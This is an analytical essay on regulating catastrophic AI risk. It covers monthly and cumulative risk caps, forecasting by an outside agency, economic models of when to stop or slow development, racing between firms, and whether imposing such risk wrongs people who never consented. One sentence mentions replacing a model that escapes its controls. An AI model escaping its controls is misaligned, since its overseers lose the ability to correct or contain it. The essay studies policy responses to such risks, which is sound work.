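*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler and two colleagues, set out arguments for and against such limits before the monthly cap was proposed. The arguments in favor are that a stated limit brings a company's conduct closer to what society cares about and makes it harder for the company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing an alarming estimate. A limit also directs safety spending to where the risk is greatest and leaves companies free to find better safeguards than today's. The arguments against are that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, partly because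 people can use a general-purpose technology in so many ways, and that a limit rewards whoever produces a low estimate. Choosing a limit also means weighing harms against benefits and the cost of precautions.

Koessler and her colleagues concluded that companies should use risk limits to help set their capability thresholds, and should rely mainly on those thresholds. They recommended that risk limits inform decisions but not settle them until risk estimates improve. A binding monthly cap goes further than they recommended.

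In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that an outside or government agency, instead of the companies, estimate the risks. The agency would build forecasting programs with read-only access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes. Each program would independently forecast the chance of particular dangerous events, such as a biological disaster, within one, three, six and twelve months. High forecasts would trigger regulation. Companies would have less room to dispute the forecasts because the programs would assess them all in the same way, but the agency would build the programs on leading AI models, which those same companies make.

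Forecasts of smaller disasters have the advantage that people can later check them against events, but this takes a long time. Three companies produce 36 company-months of evidence a year. If the true monthly risk of some lesser disaster is 1 per cent per company, the chance of a year without one is 70 per cent. If the risk is 3 per cent, the chance is 33 per cent. Such a year is only about twice as likely under the lower figure as under the higher.

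OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed limits that are easier to measure. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026), he wants companies to agree not to cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he gave no starting figure. Like computing power, perplexity does not show whether a model is dangerous. But an inspector could check it in an afternoon, and a company would find it hard to dispute the result.

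### Does a quiet month restore the budget?

Mercury accumulates in a pond and carbon dioxide in the air, but risk does not seem to accumulate in the same way. If a company takes a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in January and nothing happens, February is no more dangerous as a result. On this view, a risk budget never runs out, and a regulator who forbade a worthwhile risk in month 31 because the company had used its allowance in the first 30 would be like a gambler who thinks a coin is due to come up tails.

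This is correct for February alone, but a government deciding in January whether to allow a 30-month project must consider the risk over all 30 months. Suppose the project's benefits arrive only when it is complete, and the public would accept up to a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe to get them. At 1 per cent a month the total risk is 26 per cent, so the government should refuse. But suppose the company starts anyway and completes 20 months safely. The remaining ten months carry a risk of 9.6 per cent, so by the same standard the government should let it finish. If companies can foresee this, they have a reason to start projects that the government would not have approved as a whole. A cumulative limit fixed at the outset removes that reason.

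A limit on total risk also reduces the damage from a bad estimate of the monthly risk. If assessors estimate 1 per cent a month and the true risk is 3 per cent, a company that stops after ten months has run a 26 per cent risk when it believed it was running about 10 per cent. If it continues for 30 months, the risk is 60 per cent. The assessors would have little chance of discovering their mistake in time.

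Some dangers persist after a month without a catastrophe. If a company releases a model with open weights in January, criminals can still use it in June. That kind of risk resembles the mercury, so each release leaves less room for the next, whatever has happened so far.

None of this would justify refusing a month's work that lowers the total danger, for example by replacing a model that escapes its controls with one that doesn't. A cumulative limit would block such work if it counted the new risks but not the old ones the work removed.

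### Stopping when the gains shrink

The economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) when a society should stop using AI that makes it richer but may kill everyone. A simple version of the problem has a neat answer. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate *g* and kills everyone with probability *δ*. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year is worth the risk as long as *g* is greater than *δv*, so society should stop when

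*v* = *g*/*δ*.

With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent a year, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. Suppose *v* is 6 today. As people get richer, more consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive, so *v* rises, and the stopping time depends heavily on how quickly. If a 1 per cent rise in consumption always brings the same satisfaction, society should run the AI for 40 years. If it survived, it would be 55 times as rich, but it would have taken a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If a 1 per cent rise is worth only half as much to people who are twice as rich, society should stop after four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of 4.4 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, society should never start in either case, because *g*/*δ* is then 5 and *v* is already 6.

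Under this rule, society stops when another year of growth is no longer worth the danger, regardless of the risk it has already survived. The limit on cumulative risk is a result of the calculation, not a budget set in advance.

The same reasoning gives a discouraging result for the AI Futures Project's example. Three companies with separate risks of 1 per cent a month together run a 30 per cent risk in a year. Even with the more optimistic view of consumption, people would accept a one-off gamble like that only if the survivors became about fourteen times as rich. AI that also cured diseases could justify a greater risk, because it would save lives as well as endanger them. The calculation leaves out people not yet born, and counting them would make the loss larger. It also compares using the AI with not using it, whereas the AI Futures Project compares a regulated race with an unregulated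 one.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) writes that Jones's 2025 follow-up examines how much to spend on reducing the risk and ends with the question of whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

### Racing ahead and then waiting

In Jones's model, society makes one decision for everybody. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety, which includes research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a steady rate slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the safety level. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

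When the danger above the safety level is low, both firms race. When it is high, only restraint is stable. In between, either can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour restraint, but in the simplest version of the model, racing can remain stable even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can.

Suppose that two firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both race and by 10 per cent when both keep pace with safety, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the safety level. Together, the firms do better by holding back only if the hazard exceeds 10 per cent a year, the growth they would give up. In Jones's problem, speed also brought 10 per cent extra growth, but a society that valued life at 6 would refuse any hazard above 1.7 per cent. The firms tolerate about six times as much because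 they lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they cared about losses to the rest of society. A hazard above 10 per cent makes restraint better for the pair, but it may not be enough to stop one firm from speeding up alone to take customers from its rival.

In this model, a leading firm can show restraint and still be unsafe. It may race some distance above the safety level and then pause until safety or its rival catches up, while the firm behind races throughout. Suppose safety improves at half of full speed and the leader starts at the safety level. If the leader races for six months, safety takes another six months to catch up, so the danger lasts a year. At a hazard of 10 per cent a year, the leader would run a risk of about 0.8 per cent a month and would never break the AI Futures Project's example cap.

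Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models before deploying them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. If that is right, outside assessors with access to unreleased models could help even without a cap, provided rivals learned what the assessors found. But their model takes safety progress as given, so it cannot show what happens when a firm moves researchers and computers into safety work.

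### A ceiling and a deadline

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator with two constraints. The monthly risk of AI catastrophe must never exceed a ceiling, and no stage of AI development may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival country could use a longer delay to overtake. Whether the regulator can meet both constraints depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

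Gan borrows the AI Futures Project's figures of 18 months at full speed and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The ceiling is about 4.9 per cent a month for the whole industry, or 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. Without any safety research, operating the last and most capable model would lead to a catastrophe within eleven days on average. That hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it almost six times. Gan assumes that a company devoting all its computing power to safety needs 2.9 months for each halving, or 17 months in all. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months' grace.

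No plan could keep both promises if safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. At half the assumed productivity, for example, the halvings would take 34 months. This part of the argument depends on only three numbers (the reduction required, the fastest possible rate of learning and the time allowed), so readers who doubt Gan's figures can substitute their own.

One plan that works is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then develop AI at the original pace. Because computing power quadruples in that year, development afterwards needs only an eighth of it instead of half, which leaves the rest for safety research. The plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed figure, and at 69 per cent the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers would get no service for 30 months. Gan doesn't know whether any plan works if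 productivity is between 57 and 69 per cent. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was no lower than the assumed figure, a different plan would reduce the value of five years' service to customers by only 4.1 per cent, with the same 8 per cent risk.

Slowing down can also raise the risk of catastrophe. Gan separates the danger of operating a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger one. A slower company takes the same steps but operates each dangerous model for longer. If safety research achieved nothing, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's scenario. Such rules fix the dates instead of the risk. A ceiling would let the dates vary to keep the risk fixed, much as Weitzman's carbon tax fixed the price and let emissions vary.

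The monthly ceiling alone does little to limit the total risk. A company that ran a hazard of 4.9 per cent a month for 30 months would face a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk in Gan's plan is much lower only because the hazard stays well below the ceiling until the last months. Gan notes that a limit on the cumulative hazard would bound the total directly, but would be just as hard to reconcile with the deadline.

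Gan presents all these figures as an illustration. The results depend on the productivity of safety research, which Gan estimates from the AI Futures Project's judgment that its regime would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, assuming that the regime works like a year's pause. The arithmetic still gives a regulator good reason not to promise both a low risk and a short delay until it has measured how much safety research achieves.

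### Is it a tragedy of the commons?

In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez explains that a company that holds back gives its rivals time to win its customers, investors and researchers. The situation seems similar to Hardin's pasture, since every company might agree that a slowdown would be safer, but none wants to go first.

But using a shared resource leaves less for others, whereas if one company takes a 1 per cent risk this month and the world survives, its rivals have as much room for risk next month as before, except for dangers that persist. Risk, like carbon emissions, becomes a shared resource in the full sense once somebody caps the total, because any risk one company takes then reduces what the others may take.

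Fudenberg and Koh's model resembles fishing more closely, even without a legal limit. Companies can safely advance as fast as safety improves, so the room for progress renews itself like a fish stock. But the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so a second firm that catches up adds no danger, whereas a second fishing fleet always takes more fish. The resemblance is closer if each company adds its own danger, as in the table of monthly risks.

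A stronger objection is that developers bear the loss too. Hardin's herdsman adds an animal because the other herdsmen bear most of the harm. A company that causes human extinction loses everything it has, and sharing the disaster with rivals does not reduce that loss. On this view, its owners already have the best possible reason to be cautious, and any recklessness comes from misjudging the risk.

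Suppose that moving a month faster earns a company $10 billion and adds a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. If its owners value everything they would lose at $500 billion, their expected loss is $5 billion, and they go ahead. If they valued it at $1.5 trillion, they would stop, so the objection is right that a large enough stake makes a company careful. But if three companies each have $500 billion at stake, their combined expected loss is $15 billion, which is more than the $10 billion gain, and the first company counted only a third of it. It also counted none of the expected deaths outside the companies, which come to about 83 million if the catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people. The problem is that the company leaves out other people's losses, even though it would lose everything itself.

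Some of the $10 billion may also be a prize taken from a rival, in which case the industry as a whole gains less than that from the hurry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two causes of haste. In the paper, three companies share the danger, each would lose its whole stake in a catastrophe, and arriving first improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

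| Situation in Gan's model | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 55 months | 12 per cent |
| One rule binds all three, set to maximise their joint value | 69 months | 6 per cent |

Removing the prize for speed removes most of the danger, even though each company still ignores its rivals' losses. That suggests the problem is more a race than a commons. But the result depends on the order in which the causes are removed. If the companies first start counting the whole loss from their own research and keep competing for the prize, the risk falls to 33 per cent, which is more than half of the possible improvement. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into developing stronger models, and attributes to the prize whatever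 haste the other causes cannot explain. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the prize accounts for less than half of the gap on average.

The two explanations call for somewhat different remedies. If the main problem is that companies don't bear the full losses from a disaster, a tax or legal liability could make them bear more, at least for disasters after which courts still function. If the main problem is the prize for winning, companies need assurance that their rivals are slowing too, which fits the copying of unsafe moves in the AI race experiment. Restraint by one company does little in Gan's model. If one of the three slows to the pace the joint rule would require, the others slow only partly, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies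 signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but not to any pace.

Either way, most of the people at risk are not developers. Ostrom's villagers could govern their pasture because those who used it would also bear the loss if it were ruined. Three companies that made an equally good agreement among themselves would still be deciding how much risk to impose on everyone else.

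### Gambles that come off

Suppose each of the three companies keeps to a 1 per cent risk a month for a year and nothing goes wrong. Together they have run a 30 per cent risk of a permanent catastrophe. Everyone is alive, and many people are better off, so on the usual baseline nobody has suffered direct harm.

The expected loss doesn't show that the risk was itself a loss, because it describes people's prospects and not what happened to them. In January, a woman with 40 years left to live had an expected loss of 12 years. By December she still has 39 years left, just as she would have had without the risk.

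More plausibly, the companies may have wronged her without harming her. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a hundred-chamber revolver, spins it and fires at a sleeping neighbour. The gun doesn't go off, and she never finds out. He has made her no worse off, but he risked her life for his own reasons without asking her, and she would very likely have a complaint if she learned of it. Mill took a similar view of the law's reach. He thought an act fell outside the sphere of personal liberty if it caused damage or created a definite risk of it.

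Nozick raised the difficulty that almost everything people do puts others at some slight risk. If any chance of killing somebody wronged them, nobody could permissibly drive to work. Unlike the man with the revolver, drivers can answer that the risk is tiny, that they follow rules which protect pedestrians, and that pedestrians also benefit from roads and often drive themselves.

AI companies can make part of this argument, since people all over the world would benefit from new medicines and cheaper services. But the risk in the example is far from tiny, and the people exposed to it impose no comparable risk on the companies. They can't opt out, and most of them have no vote in the country that would set the cap. An American law could make the risk legitimate for American voters, just as Feinberg's regulator makes a driver's share of the exhaust legitimate. It is less clear whether it could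 do the same for a farmer in Indonesia. The best argument to her would be that she would face a greater danger if the American companies stopped and others took their place. That argument depends on marginal risk, and she might reasonably ask someone other than the companies to check it.

The law already punishes drunk drivers who get home safely, partly because waiting for a death would make the penalty depend on luck. With extinction, waiting would mean no penalty, since nobody would be left to impose it. The government would have to penalise a company whose assessed risk exceeded the monthly cap even if nothing happened. The company could always reply that the assessors were wrong and its work had been safe, and nobody could prove otherwise. The law would therefore have to define a breach as assessed risk above the cap, and let the company challenge the assessment before the work began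 but not after it ended without incident.
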